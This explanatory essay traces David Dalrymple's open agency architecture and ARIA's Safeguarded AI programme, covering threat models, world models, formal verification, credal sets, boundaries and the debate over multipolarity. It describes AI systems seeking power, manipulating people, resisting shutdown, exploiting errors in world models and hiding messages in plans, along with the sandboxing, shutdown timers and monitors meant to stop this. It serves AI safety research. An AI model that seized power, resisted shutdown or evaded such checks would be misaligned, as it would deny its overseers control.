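# Open agency architecture as a route to a stable multipolar world

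## What is the open agency architecture, and what world was it meant to bring about?

The open agency architecture (OAA) is a plan for getting useful work out of very powerful AI without having to trust it. David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) set it out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* in December 2022. AI systems would first help people write down how the relevant part of the world behaves (a world model) and what must not happen in it (a specification). Other AI systems would then look for a plan, and a checking program would have to prove that the plan very probably keeps to the specification. Human representatives would review the result before it was used in the real world. Dalrymple wanted the system to be used first to protect civilisation from dangerous AI built by anyone else, giving people time for the harder question of what they want from AI in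 the long run.

Dalrymple called the open agency architecture (OAA) more a research agenda than an engineering one, and put its chance of working in time at about 30 per cent, in a reply to a reader of his *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023).

### The question behind the plan

In December 2022 Dalrymple asked what strategy would be best for building an AI that helps people end the acute risk period ethically, without itself creating catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build or release an AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe. That AI might be rogue, meaning that it acts against human interests outside anyone's effective control, or it might perfectly obey someone with terrible aims.

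Dalrymple's goal is a system that prevents catastrophe, which doesn't require a theory of the good life. This is a lower target than aligning an AI with everything humans value or making one do exactly what its operators specify, the problems researchers more often study. Dalrymple thought both might be useful subproblems but that neither was probably on the critical path.

It also doesn't need to be a sovereign, the field's word for an AI with open-ended authority to act in the world on its own judgement. davidad wrote that he wouldn't object if critics said the plan "routes around" the central problem of AI alignment, if by that they mean the problem of building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever.

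What could go wrong in the meantime? Dalrymple, who calls his outlook neorealist, listed five threats.

- **Misuse.** A person or group uses an AI to destroy the world, or to take it over permanently and lock in their own values. A model that only answers questions might be enough.
- **Power-seeking.** An AI does the same on its own account, with advanced means of force.
- **Economic squeeze.** AI systems acquire nearly all the means of production through a long run of individually innocent transactions, until humans have little say over how anyone uses resources.
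- **Superpersuasion.** AI systems produce material that reliably makes humans adopt whatever goals the systems happen to have.
- **Security dilemma.** New weapons favour the attacker, and military AIs cannot make credible promises to one another. One reason is that an AI which always accepts correction from its operators cannot bind itself, since the operators may change its instructions tomorrow. Each side's best strategy may then be a risky first strike, with retaliation escalating from there.

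Dalrymple describes the security dilemma as almost surely a failure of a world with many powers. He thinks the economic squeeze would also most likely come from many interacting systems, though a single agent could cause it, especially one successfully trained never to use force. The other threats could come from either a single AI or many. For instance, many AIs might jointly shape a new human culture around an alien ideology, or several might seek power through coordination mechanisms that exclude humans.

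This list poses a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve a world of many powers. Misuse and power-seeking threaten such a world with conquest. Under the security dilemma, the rival powers bring on the disaster themselves, so defending only against would-be conquerors would not reduce that danger.

Dalrymple adopted what he calls a quasi-worst-case assumption instead of estimating how likely each threat was. Training selects an AI by its score on some objective, and many AIs could reach the same score but behave differently elsewhere. He assumes that training selects whichever of these would be worst for human survival. The plan relies heavily on proof because, under this assumption, good behaviour in tests is no evidence of good behaviour outside them. The assumption is "quasi" worst-case because it still lets designers hide facts about the real world from the AI, however capable the AI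 is.

Dalrymple's standard for success is political as much as technical. A good strategy must be a strong Pareto improvement for a coalition, meaning that every member does better than it otherwise would, judged by the members' actual preferences if they were well informed. The coalition must be large enough to carry out the strategy, which he takes to be roughly a weighted majority of the decision-makers who matter for AI. He therefore starts from a world with several powers and looks for an agreement that enough of them would sign. He does not require all of them to sign, and the position of those left outside is one of the harder problems the plan raises.

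### One power or many

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for what might come afterwards. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In the alternative, a multipolar world, several independent powers persist and none can dictate to the rest.

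Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean something much broader than the world government or world dictator people tend to imagine. It could be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed nearly invisible in daily life and only enforced a few background conditions, such as security. Even a moral code might qualify if everyone came to follow it, compliance were enforceable, and it prescribed enough to coordinate world society towards goals. Within a singleton, enormous numbers of agents could pursue quite different ends, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

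That breadth makes the OAA hard to classify. If two hundred governments lived under one set of AI rules that none of them could break, the world would look multipolar on a map, but whether it was a singleton would depend on what the enforcer of those rules controlled. An enforcer that could defeat every challenge to itself but left taxes and borders alone would fit half of Bostrom's description, and reasonable people could classify that world either way.

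Bostrom argues that a singleton can solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as dangerous arms races. But he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, and with good enough surveillance the change might be permanent. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to somewhere better.

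### What the name takes from Drexler

The phrase "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), credit his model as the source of the architecture's name and many of its high-level ideas. Drexler published *The Open Agency Model* in early 2023, after Dalrymple's post, so the idea was presumably in circulation before he wrote it up.

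Drexler's target is the picture of advanced AI as one unified agent that holds its own goals, makes its own plans, perhaps in secret, and carries them out itself. He proposes splitting the work up, in roughly the way people already organise large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug:

1. People give a goal to a varied set of generative models, which propose many different plans. Most of the proposals go in the bin.
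2. Separate systems criticise and compare the proposals and help people to choose among them.
3. Task-specific agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, each with a budget and a schedule.
4. Independent monitors evaluate the results, and people revise the plan.

No single system sets the goal, makes the plan, executes it and then reports on its own performance. Drexler thinks this makes imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic.

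Drexler writes that people who think in terms of unified agents tend to end up calling for a dominant AI that is both well-behaved and strong enough to suppress badly behaved competitors everywhere. With an open agency, many systems could instead collectively make catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, without any one agent dominating the world. This would require human coordination, which Drexler concedes may be difficult.

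An open agency divides labour inside an AI system, but this does not mean that power stays divided among states. Drexler stresses that his architecture describes roles and relationships rather than the systems that fill them, and that one very capable model could in principle perform every role. A company, a dictatorship or a world government could run itself as an open agency.

Dalrymple's original design keeps Drexler's separated roles, with different systems for modelling the world, eliciting what people want, planning and acting. However, it gives control over action to a single verified top-level policy, which directs many narrower AI systems. Kolly and Segerie compare the design to an international organisation. The comparison fits the people who would deliberate over the system, but it fits the AI they would deploy less well.

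### From a forum post to a government programme

The plan changed a good deal over four years, and statements about it often go wrong by mixing up the dates.

- **December 2022:** Dalrymple publishes his threat model and guiding question, then the OAA post.
- **April 2023:** Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie publish their long explanation. It draws on discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread it and largely wrote its annex.
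- **August 2023:** Dalrymple lists thirteen core problems of AI safety and how the OAA would deal with each.
- **Early 2024:** Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, lays out a research programme for ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview with him from 2026, gives the programme's budget as £59 million.
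- **November 2025:** Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the programme is dropping its planned machine-learning work in favour of broader mathematical tools.
- **May 2026:** Nora Ammann, by now the programme's director, issues a new thesis. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, judges timely international agreement on the original approach less likely and turns to making society more resilient. Dalrymple, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, has moved to the role of technical advisor.

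Dalrymple's proposal changed in an important way in early 2024. Until then, he described one system for the whole planet. A founding coalition of the states, companies or other parties that jointly built and governed the system would bargain over what it should do, then deploy a single top-level policy with a time limit, which might be decades long. In a footnote, he mentions an initial period in which the agent would be "building planetary-scale infrastructure". In a comment, he describes the aim as an "anti-AGI defensive TAI", a transformative AI meant to protect against artificial general intelligence.

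The ARIA thesis has no such planetary policy. It centres on a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI act only with a checked proof that it stays within agreed limits. Dalrymple defines those limits "for a given application". He wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, with electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as candidates. Different organisations could run different safeguarded systems. In his ultimate vision, they could also verify each other's proof certificates (machine-checkable records that an AI system meets its specification) to confirm that everyone complied with internationally agreed norms. Defence against rogue AI is still one of the thesis's eventual applications.

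In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note to the 2022 post calling it largely outdated. He wrote that he had stopped using "OAA" as a proper name but still considered Safeguarded AI to be *an* open agency architecture. The goal also stayed much the same. His most ambitious hope in 2024 was that the leading players would use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the world could withstand rogue AI, in under fifteen years. It would then be safe to release superhuman agents without such restrictions. But control moved from one jointly governed policy to many gatekeepers under shared norms. An argument that the OAA amounts to a world-ruling machine therefore applies far more to the version of 2022 and 2023 than to its successor.

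### Did Dalrymple promise a multipolar world?

David Dalrymple did not present the open agency architecture as a route to a stable multipolar world, at least not in the 2022 plan, the 2023 problem list or the 2024 thesis. In 2022 he used the word "multipolar" to label the security dilemma as a failure. He did, however, say several things relevant to that goal.

Dalrymple's most direct statement on world government is in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. He writes that dangerous capabilities will be necessary and that they call for reasonable governance, which "does not mean creating one world government" but does mean negotiating the system's objectives internationally. But he also asks for effectively global limits on computing power, with monitoring to enforce them. A world government is only one type of singleton in Bostrom's sense, so ruling it out does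 not rule out the others.

An appendix to the ARIA thesis comes closer. Dalrymple models two players racing to build advanced AI. He calls his safe design "multilateralist", and so assumes that if the winner's AI follows it, the loser ends up with at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets. If the winner instead uses unrestricted AI and no accident happens, he puts the loser's share at 10 per cent. Both figures are assumptions, so they aren't evidence of what would happen. They also describe how well the loser fares rather than whether it keeps any independent power, so a sufficiently generous singleton would meet the 99 per cent condition as easily as a balance of power would.

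Early on, Dalrymple described the system as temporary, a "stop-gap" to forestall catastrophe while people work on the deeper philosophy. The phrase "stable end state", sometimes applied to the plan, comes from a reviewer's comment on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of it. The reviewer considered the

 plan an end state because it offers no safe way to automate further safety research. That may be a fair criticism of where the plan would lead, but Dalrymple did not state it as his aim.

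He expressed his strongest support for many centres of power only in 2026, after he had left the director's job and taken up a different approach to alignment. According to the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution, which paraphrase him, he favours a "polycentric council" of five to thirty-one AI systems with varied cultures and model weights, set up so that a defection by any one of them would not matter. According to the same notes, the OAA assumed that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely, a premise he no longer considers viable.

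## How would such a system be built and checked?

The 2022 design separates three jobs: describing the world and what people want from it, planning from that description, and acting in real time. davidad took some encouragement from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans inside it. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, so keeping the model separate from the rest of the system need not make the system weak. But his plan depends on a model that people can read, and DeepMind did not train MuZero to have one.

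### From a world model to a working system

Language models of roughly human ability, which Dalrymple calls modellers, first turn scientific knowledge into formal models. Human experts then check these models, much as programmers review one another's code. Kolly and Segerie expect the experts to review every line. This produces many models at different scales, and the experts use the finer ones only where they matter. For example, if a robot is working in a room with a chemistry experiment, the model must include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion, but without the experiment it does not need to simulate molecules.

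Where scientists disagree, the world model keeps the rival theories side by side. Version-control software, like that used by programmers for shared code, records who has approved each piece and where the experts have agreed to disagree. Some modellers look for sequences of events that the formal model allows but that would astonish an expert, since these may point to a mistake.

Other AI systems, called elicitors, help people state what they want in the language of the world model. Some of them look for gaps in these statements by searching for futures that satisfy everything written so far but that people would hate. Most of the resulting statements are prohibitions. Dalrymple hoped to express many of them in terms of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and everything outside it. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, he accepts that the system could protect people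 from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer arises inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing it.

In the next stage, planning, language models generate rough strategies, and a neural network improves them by reinforcement learning (trial and error inside the world model). A simulator supplies pessimistic outcomes, so the network trains against ways its current strategy could go wrong. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action, or assigns probabilities to several, given any history of actions and observations.

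Then a program proves a limit on how badly the policy could do across everything the world model allows, which is called model checking. The limit covers every situation in the world model, including ones nobody thought to test. Clever AI systems guide the search for the proof, but Dalrymple wants algorithms in which a bad guess can slow the search but cannot produce a false result. One example is branch and bound, which splits the possibilities into groups, proves a limit for each group, and splits again wherever the limit is too loose. An AI can suggest where to split. If its suggestions are bad, or even malicious, the program takes longer, but the limits it proves are still true.

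Different stakeholders will prefer different policies, so a bargaining procedure picks one, and the stakeholders' representatives vote on whether to use it. Kolly and Segerie also include more conventional checks, such as red-teaming, in which people try to make the system misbehave.

The approved policy becomes the top-level policy. It works at a high level of abstraction and mostly writes instructions that set the training goals for narrower agents. Each narrow agent does one small job, such as writing a program, moving a robot arm or talking to a patient. Separate systems estimate the state of the world from sensor data, which makes it harder for any one component to give the top-level policy false information.

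Kolly and Segerie suggest that a narrow agent might run for perhaps a minute and the top-level policy for perhaps a week. The week is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's 2022 post, in which he imagined a limit of decades. The difference matters because he was optimistic about writing specifications good enough to keep people safe for a few weeks. Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky.

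### What changed with the gatekeeper

For the ARIA programme, Dalrymple started from frontier models that companies had already trained. The gatekeeper adapts them for three jobs:

1. **Modelling.** AI models work with human experts to describe the part of the world that matters for a task, and to write specifications of safety and success.
2. **Proving.** AI models search for proofs that a system containing a neural network keeps the probability of harm below a stated level. They output proof certificates, which a much simpler and formally verified program checks.
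3. **Training.** A reinforcement learning process turns a powerful frontier model into a network whose behaviour is easier to prove things about. This network does the actual work, such as balancing an electricity grid.

Most of this resembles the 2022 proposal. But without a top-level policy for the whole planet, nobody has to model everything such a policy might affect. The operator of an electricity grid needs a model of the grid, the weather and the customers. Dalrymple chose test applications with this in mind. Experts should already understand the phenomenon, tiny differences in starting conditions should not overwhelm the prediction, and the difficulty should come from the large number of components. It is far from obvious that protecting a whole civilisation from rogue AI would meet those conditions.

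A typical specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Dalrymple also planned for the world model to be wrong. Monitoring software compares incoming data with the model while the system runs, and if the safety check fails, a backup policy takes over. The backup performs worse at the task, but its guarantee covers a wider range of situations.

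*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), published a few months after the ARIA thesis, placed the gatekeeper in a wider family of designs. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Every design has a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy π and world model *m*. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, which must fall within a permitted range.

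The authors grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | The intuitions of a panel of human judges | Formal statements that AI drafts and humans audit piece by piece |
| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

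The guarantee need not be an ordinary proof. After publishing the first version of his thesis, Dalrymple widened the programme to include estimates that become correct only as computing time grows, provided that their training includes a search for worst cases. This guarantee is noticeably weaker for a system with a deadline, because the estimate may still be wrong when time runs out.

### Judging a plan by its worst model

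People can estimate some of the probabilities in a world model, such as how often a turbine fails. For other questions, perhaps including which of two theories about a new pathogen is right, nobody can honestly give a probability. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty Knightian. Dalrymple handles both kinds with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, and judges each plan by how well it does under the least favourable distribution in the set.

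Suppose that three models of the world survive expert review. A proposed plan has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under model A, 1 per cent under model B and 3 per cent under model C. The specification allows at most 2 per cent. Averaging the models with equal weights gives

(0.5 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 1.5 per cent,

so the plan passes. With a credal set, the figure that counts is the largest one:

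max(0.5, 1, 3) = 3 per cent,

and the plan fails.

Someone who averages can always rescue the plan by deciding that model C is unlikely. That doesn't work with a credal set. Either the experts show that model C is wrong and remove it, or the planner has to find a better plan. (Strictly speaking, the set also contains every weighted mixture of the three models. But no mixture can be worse than model C on its own, so checking the three is enough.)

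Requiring a plan to pass under every model in the set is meant to catch hidden tricks, according to a reader who summarised the proposal in the comments on davidad's 2022 post. If a hostile AI proposes a plan with such a trick, the hope is that the trick will show up in at least one model and the plan will fail under that model. The set must also let some useful plans pass, and adding a model in which every action ends in disaster would block every plan. The reader thought that much of the difficulty lay in managing both at once.

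Credal sets protect people from giving a known possibility too little weight, but they don't account for possibilities that nobody put in the set. If the true model is D, which nobody included, and the plan has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under D, the calculation above still gives 3 per cent. Kolly and Segerie concede that the method helps with known unknowns but does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns.

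### Keeping plans modest

A plan can stay within its risk limit and still involve taking control of far more than the task requires, because extra power usually makes success a little more likely. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes a series of limits on how the system scores its plans.

The score has a maximum and a minimum, or is yes or no, so the AI can't keep raising it by producing more and more of something. It also covers the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions, because a score based only on the final state of the world could reward the AI for reaching a good outcome by harmful means.

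Even with a yes-or-no goal, a system that prefers the plan most likely to succeed might choose one that seizes power to raise the probability of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Dalrymple therefore caps the probability that counts, at 98 per cent for example, so that a plan gains nothing by exceeding it. A 2 per cent chance of failure is still high if failure means a global catastrophe, but raising the cap would bring back some of the incentive to seize power.

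Plans also lose points the further the world departs from the status quo, meaning the course it would have taken if no powerful AI had acted. On its own, this penalty could backfire, because a planner could keep the departure small by controlling people so that they behaved as forecast.

Dalrymple's remedy is a world model that includes many things people might do, without assigning probabilities to them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same approach, in which the verifier has to show that a plan is safe for every behaviour in the set. Dalrymple argues that if the planner cannot tell what people would have done, it can best limit the largest possible departure from that by leaving them alone.

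The argument is neat but isn't yet a design. One reader asked how Dalrymple would define the departure, given that any useful action has knock-on effects throughout the future, and the list doesn't define it. Dalrymple also pointed out that someone could deliberately remove the agnosticism. With a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language, the same machinery would probably produce a policy that manipulates people.

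The last limit is the shutdown timer. An off switch is hard to build into an AI that pursues a goal, because being switched off usually gets in the way of the goal. Dalrymple instead sets a deadline after which nothing affects a policy's score, so the policy gains nothing by outlasting the deadline or persuading people to extend it. Gathering power is also less useful when there is little time to use it. Training rewards an orderly shutdown too, and the narrow agents' reward turns negative if they run past their time. The timer gives people regular chances to change course, but it doesn't let them stop the system early. Kolly and Segerie mention a separate option for that, which is to delete the top-level policy and go back to the earlier steps.

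Short deadlines also make the guarantee itself more credible. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality, over *n* steps, with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, this comes to about 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. A policy that ran for decades would need an extremely accurate model, or one whose errors people kept correcting.

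### Four hypotheses

davidad rested the 2022 plan on four hypotheses and thought that it would work if all of them were true.

- **Scientific Sufficiency.** People can train a world model that covers enough of the world, accurately enough, to end the acute risk period. A group of humans can also understand it fully, in the way that humans understand existing science.
- **Deontic Sufficiency.** People can identify a set of understandable conditions that would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely, and a system can meet those conditions with available technology. Dalrymple's analogy, which Kolly and Segerie report, is that you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without a deep understanding of music.
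- **Model-Checking Feasibility.** With AI speeding up the search, a formally verified program can prove useful limits on a policy's behaviour. It can do so soon enough for a sufficiently large coalition to gain by switching to this approach.
- **Time-Bounded Optimization.** Designers can set a time limit in training so that policies perform well without locking the world into anything permanent.

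Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of the time-bounded thesis and called all four theses quite plausible. He also argued that if any were false, people would find out before deploying anything, so the attempt would simply fail.

The claim that the plan would fail safely is convincing for model checking, because nobody deploys a policy if the program can't find a proof. It is much less convincing for scientific and deontic sufficiency. If the world model leaves out an important mechanism, or the specification leaves out a type of catastrophe, proofs become easier to find, and the certificate for a dangerous plan looks just like the certificate for a safe one. Human reviewers, helped by the AI systems that look for surprising or horrible futures, are the protection against such omissions.

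### Could anyone actually do this?

The world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, whether stated or not. They add that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is not enough, because the plan needs models that humans can audit, and an AI might predict the world very well using one that they can't. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between accuracy and readability, and note that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence.

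A reader of the 2023 list objected that existing tools for checking a neural network's behaviour first build a table of states and actions, which would be impossibly large for the real world. Grouping similar states would shrink the table, but the result of the check would then depend on how well they were grouped.

Dalrymple agreed that there was a trade-off between computing time and precision, but he thought a technique called interval abstraction could still give sound bounds. For a chemical tank, for example, the checker might group all temperatures between 80 and 85 degrees into one cell. The tank's chance of overheating in the next minute depends on the exact temperature, so the checker records a range that covers the whole cell, say 0.1 to 0.4 per cent, and uses the worst figure. If the limit is 0.3 per cent, the proof fails, even though the tank may be safe at 81 degrees. The checker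 can then divide the cell and try again, but if it runs out of time, the policy isn't deployed. Crude grouping can therefore make the system useless by blocking safe policies, but it can't make an unsafe policy pass.

Dalrymple did not expect existing methods to scale well. Kolly and Segerie report that researchers could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that model checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments. Dalrymple thought the really hard part came earlier, in finding a mathematical framework in which people could combine models from different sciences.

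Verification also has a limit that more computing power cannot remove. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no finite verifier can certify every rule-abiding system once systems become complex enough. The limit does not rule out a gatekeeper, which needs to approve only some useful systems rather than every safe one. If it rejects a safe system, that costs money but does not endanger anyone.

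Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a deeper worry, which he first raised about Drexler's proposal to divide AI into separate services. He argued that either the services are too weak to matter or one of them contains a general intelligence, and with it the whole alignment problem. In the OAA, that service would be the planner. Dalrymple accepted this but answered that formal specifications and model checking would point the planner at the right objective. He would also run the planner inside a formally verified computing environment, let out only the finished plan, and penalize complexity so that the plan had no room for hidden messages.

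Soares is right that the problem has moved from making the planner trustworthy to writing a world model and a specification that a very capable planner cannot exploit. Dalrymple prefers the second task because he thinks scientific principles and requirements are usually far simpler than engineering blueprints, so humans have a better chance of checking them. This is plausible for bridges and power grids, but harder to believe of a specification meant to rule out every route to global catastrophe. Soares, whom Kolly and Segerie quote, was sceptical that the technical hopes would work out, but credited Dalrymple with a plan that might be feasible if they did.

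According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple agreed that the world model would be one of humanity's biggest scientific projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of their explanation found it very implausible that a good enough simulation could be as easy to build as the collider. The reviewer suggested a robot-making factory as a minimum test of usefulness, and doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe factory with this approach. Dalrymple's comparison came without a cost estimate, so it is best read as a sign of optimism.

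Small working examples would have helped to settle these arguments. Kolly and Segerie's roadmap called for one in 2023, a toy version of the video game Super Mario using infra-Bayesianism, the theory of decision-making with credal sets that Dalrymple favoured. About two years later, one of the two wrote that nobody had built it, and called the complete lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers. The same writer argued that someone should have made the game if it was easy, and that people needed to know if it was hard. Another reader, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year, had no idea what such a game could be. According to a later comment, ARIA eventually put out a funding call for a demonstration of the gatekeeper in a video game.

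Dalrymple gave the 30 per cent estimate in reply to a reader who had pointed out that some of the mathematics was unfinished and might never yield algorithms efficient enough for so large a project. Dalrymple agreed that this was basically correct.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described formal guarantees as a very heavy burden even for fairly simple properties of software, because they took so much specialised human labour. AI can now do much of that labour. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that identifies the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines in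 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. In *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Nobody has to read every line of a Lean proof, because Lean's kernel, the program at its core, checks each step. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof's author was brilliant, careless or hostile. Formalizing a proof can also uncover problems in published work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an issue in a published argument for one of the theorems involved and had to take a different route.

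This is the division of labour that Dalrymple wanted, with untrusted AI searching for proofs and a trusted program checking them, and it works at enormous scale. That makes the Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis considerably more believable than it was in 2022, but doesn't confirm it, because theorems about groups are quite unlike bounds on a neural network that controls physical machinery. Ammann writes in ARIA's 2026 thesis that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach. She sees promise in neural certificates, where an AI learns a mathematical function with properties that would imply the system is safe, and a checker confirms that the function has them. The classic example is a quantity that behaves like energy and always falls as the system runs, which means the system must settle down.

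Mathematical proof is much less useful for establishing whether a world model is true. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. In group theory, a group is anything that fits the definition, so no real group can behave differently. But a world model makes claims about things outside the mathematics, and those claims can be wrong. For example, a proof might show that a controller will keep an electricity grid running as long as no more than two power stations fail at once. If a storm knocks out three, the grid can go down even though the proof is still valid.

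Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect model of physical laws would not reveal whether a particular molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. People have to learn such facts by observation. Any errors in the model are more dangerous when the planner is powerful. It searches through huge numbers of plans for those that score well and pass the check, and a plan that exploits an error may do both.

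AI can help to write the models as well as the proofs, but Lean offers much less protection against errors in the models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes a 2025 case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether they meant the right thing remained unresolved. The survey finds that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits and no-go areas, are easier to specify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they are hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that agents should learn models that people can also analyse formally, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error that simplification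 introduces.

Ammann concludes that as proof and verification scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so humans must audit those most carefully. Monitoring the system while it runs can catch some of the remaining mistakes, but this only helps if there is something safe to switch to. An electricity grid operator can fall back on a simpler controller, but it is much less clear what the backup would be for a top-level policy halfway through building planetary infrastructure.

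## How would it defend the world against rogue AI?

Dalrymple wrote far more about how to check a defensive AI than about what the AI would then do. The best clue in the 2022 plan is a footnote about building planetary-scale infrastructure, though he doesn't say what the infrastructure is. During construction, he would score the system only on the harm that its own actions add. The footnote implies that after this initial period, all harm would count, whoever causes it.

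Suppose rogue AIs would kill a thousand people a year if nobody stopped them, and the system's own activities would kill two more. During construction, the system's score depends only on the two deaths from its own activities. Afterwards, it depends on all 1,002 deaths, and the system can't bring that number close to zero without dealing with the rogue AIs.

The plan mostly leaves open how it would deal with rogue AIs. Kolly and Segerie say that the stakeholders would choose, and give as examples "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". The chatbot would be an odd choice, because the plan lists superpersuasion as a threat.

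In the more practical 2024 thesis, Dalrymple expected organisations to adopt gated AI because it would run their systems better and more reliably. His list of possible uses includes power grids, supply chains, air traffic control, medical devices and the tracking of infectious diseases. He argued that as safeguarded systems spread through such areas, civilisation as a whole would become less vulnerable to rogue AI.

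### Hardening or prevention

Defenders can protect people from a rogue AI by making its targets hard to attack or by stopping anyone from building it. In 2023, Dalrymple intended the system to do the second. When a reader of *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* asked whether the protective AI was supposed to block every powerful AI that humans had not approved, perhaps recognising approval by a cryptographic signature, Dalrymple said yes.

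The 2024 thesis instead discusses defending humanity. A commenter on *Safety First*, a collection of Dalrymple's statements about avoiding catastrophe before attempting full alignment, noticed the difference. The commenter had thought the goal was "ethical global non-proliferation", so that rogue AIs would never exist, but the proposal now seemed to be that good enough AI would protect people from bad AI.

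A country could pursue both prevention and hardening, but prevention needs limits on computing power and someone to enforce them everywhere. With hardening, a government can secure its own power grid without having any say over what other governments build. Hardening is therefore more attractive to anyone who wants to keep a world of many powers, provided that it works.

### What would count as an attack?

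A defence that relies on proof needs a formal definition of harm. Dalrymple hoped to get most of that definition from boundaries, an idea that the AI researcher Andrew Critch had developed. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. Examples include a person's skin, a cell membrane, a garden fence, a computer firewall and a national border.

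The mathematics uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off the inside of something from the outside. In the simplest version,

P(inside, outside | boundary) = P(inside | boundary) × P(outside | boundary).

The equation means that if you already know the state of the boundary, learning more about the outside gives you no further information about the inside. Cold weather, for instance, affects a person's body through the skin and lungs. Real boundaries leak a little, so the equation holds only approximately.

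Dalrymple counts an action as crossing a boundary if it makes this separation break down more than it otherwise would have. A bullet crosses a boundary because it changes the inside of a body in ways that can't be predicted from what normally passes through the skin and senses, whereas ordinary conversation does not cross one. Walling someone into their house probably does, since a model of a normal person includes the ability to walk down the street.

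The plan leaves out cancer because a tumour grows inside the boundary, but a strict protector could also interfere with treatment. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the scalpel at the skin. Critch's more ambitious idea, boundary protocols, would allow the patient to consent to the operation. Dalrymple thought this would be strictly better than his own version if it worked, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

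Respecting boundaries also wouldn't prevent neglect, because letting someone starve crosses no boundary. People would therefore have to specify a few positive goals separately, such as clean water, food and breathable air. Dalrymple agreed in the same dialogue that boundaries would supply much of what safety requires, but not all of it.

People would also have to decide where some of the boundaries lie. One commenter on the dialogue asked how much of a toxin you can give someone before it counts as a violation. Carbon dioxide from your breath must be allowed, and presumably so must a glass of wine. The same commenter pointed out that property and local sovereignty depend on law and custom, and suggested building systems around the boundaries the law already protects. That sounds sensible for a garden fence but is less helpful for a disputed national border, because the two sides would have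 to settle the dispute before anyone could write the specification.

### Software

The best evidence for verified defence comes from software, where a proof can cover even inputs that an attacker designed to break the program.

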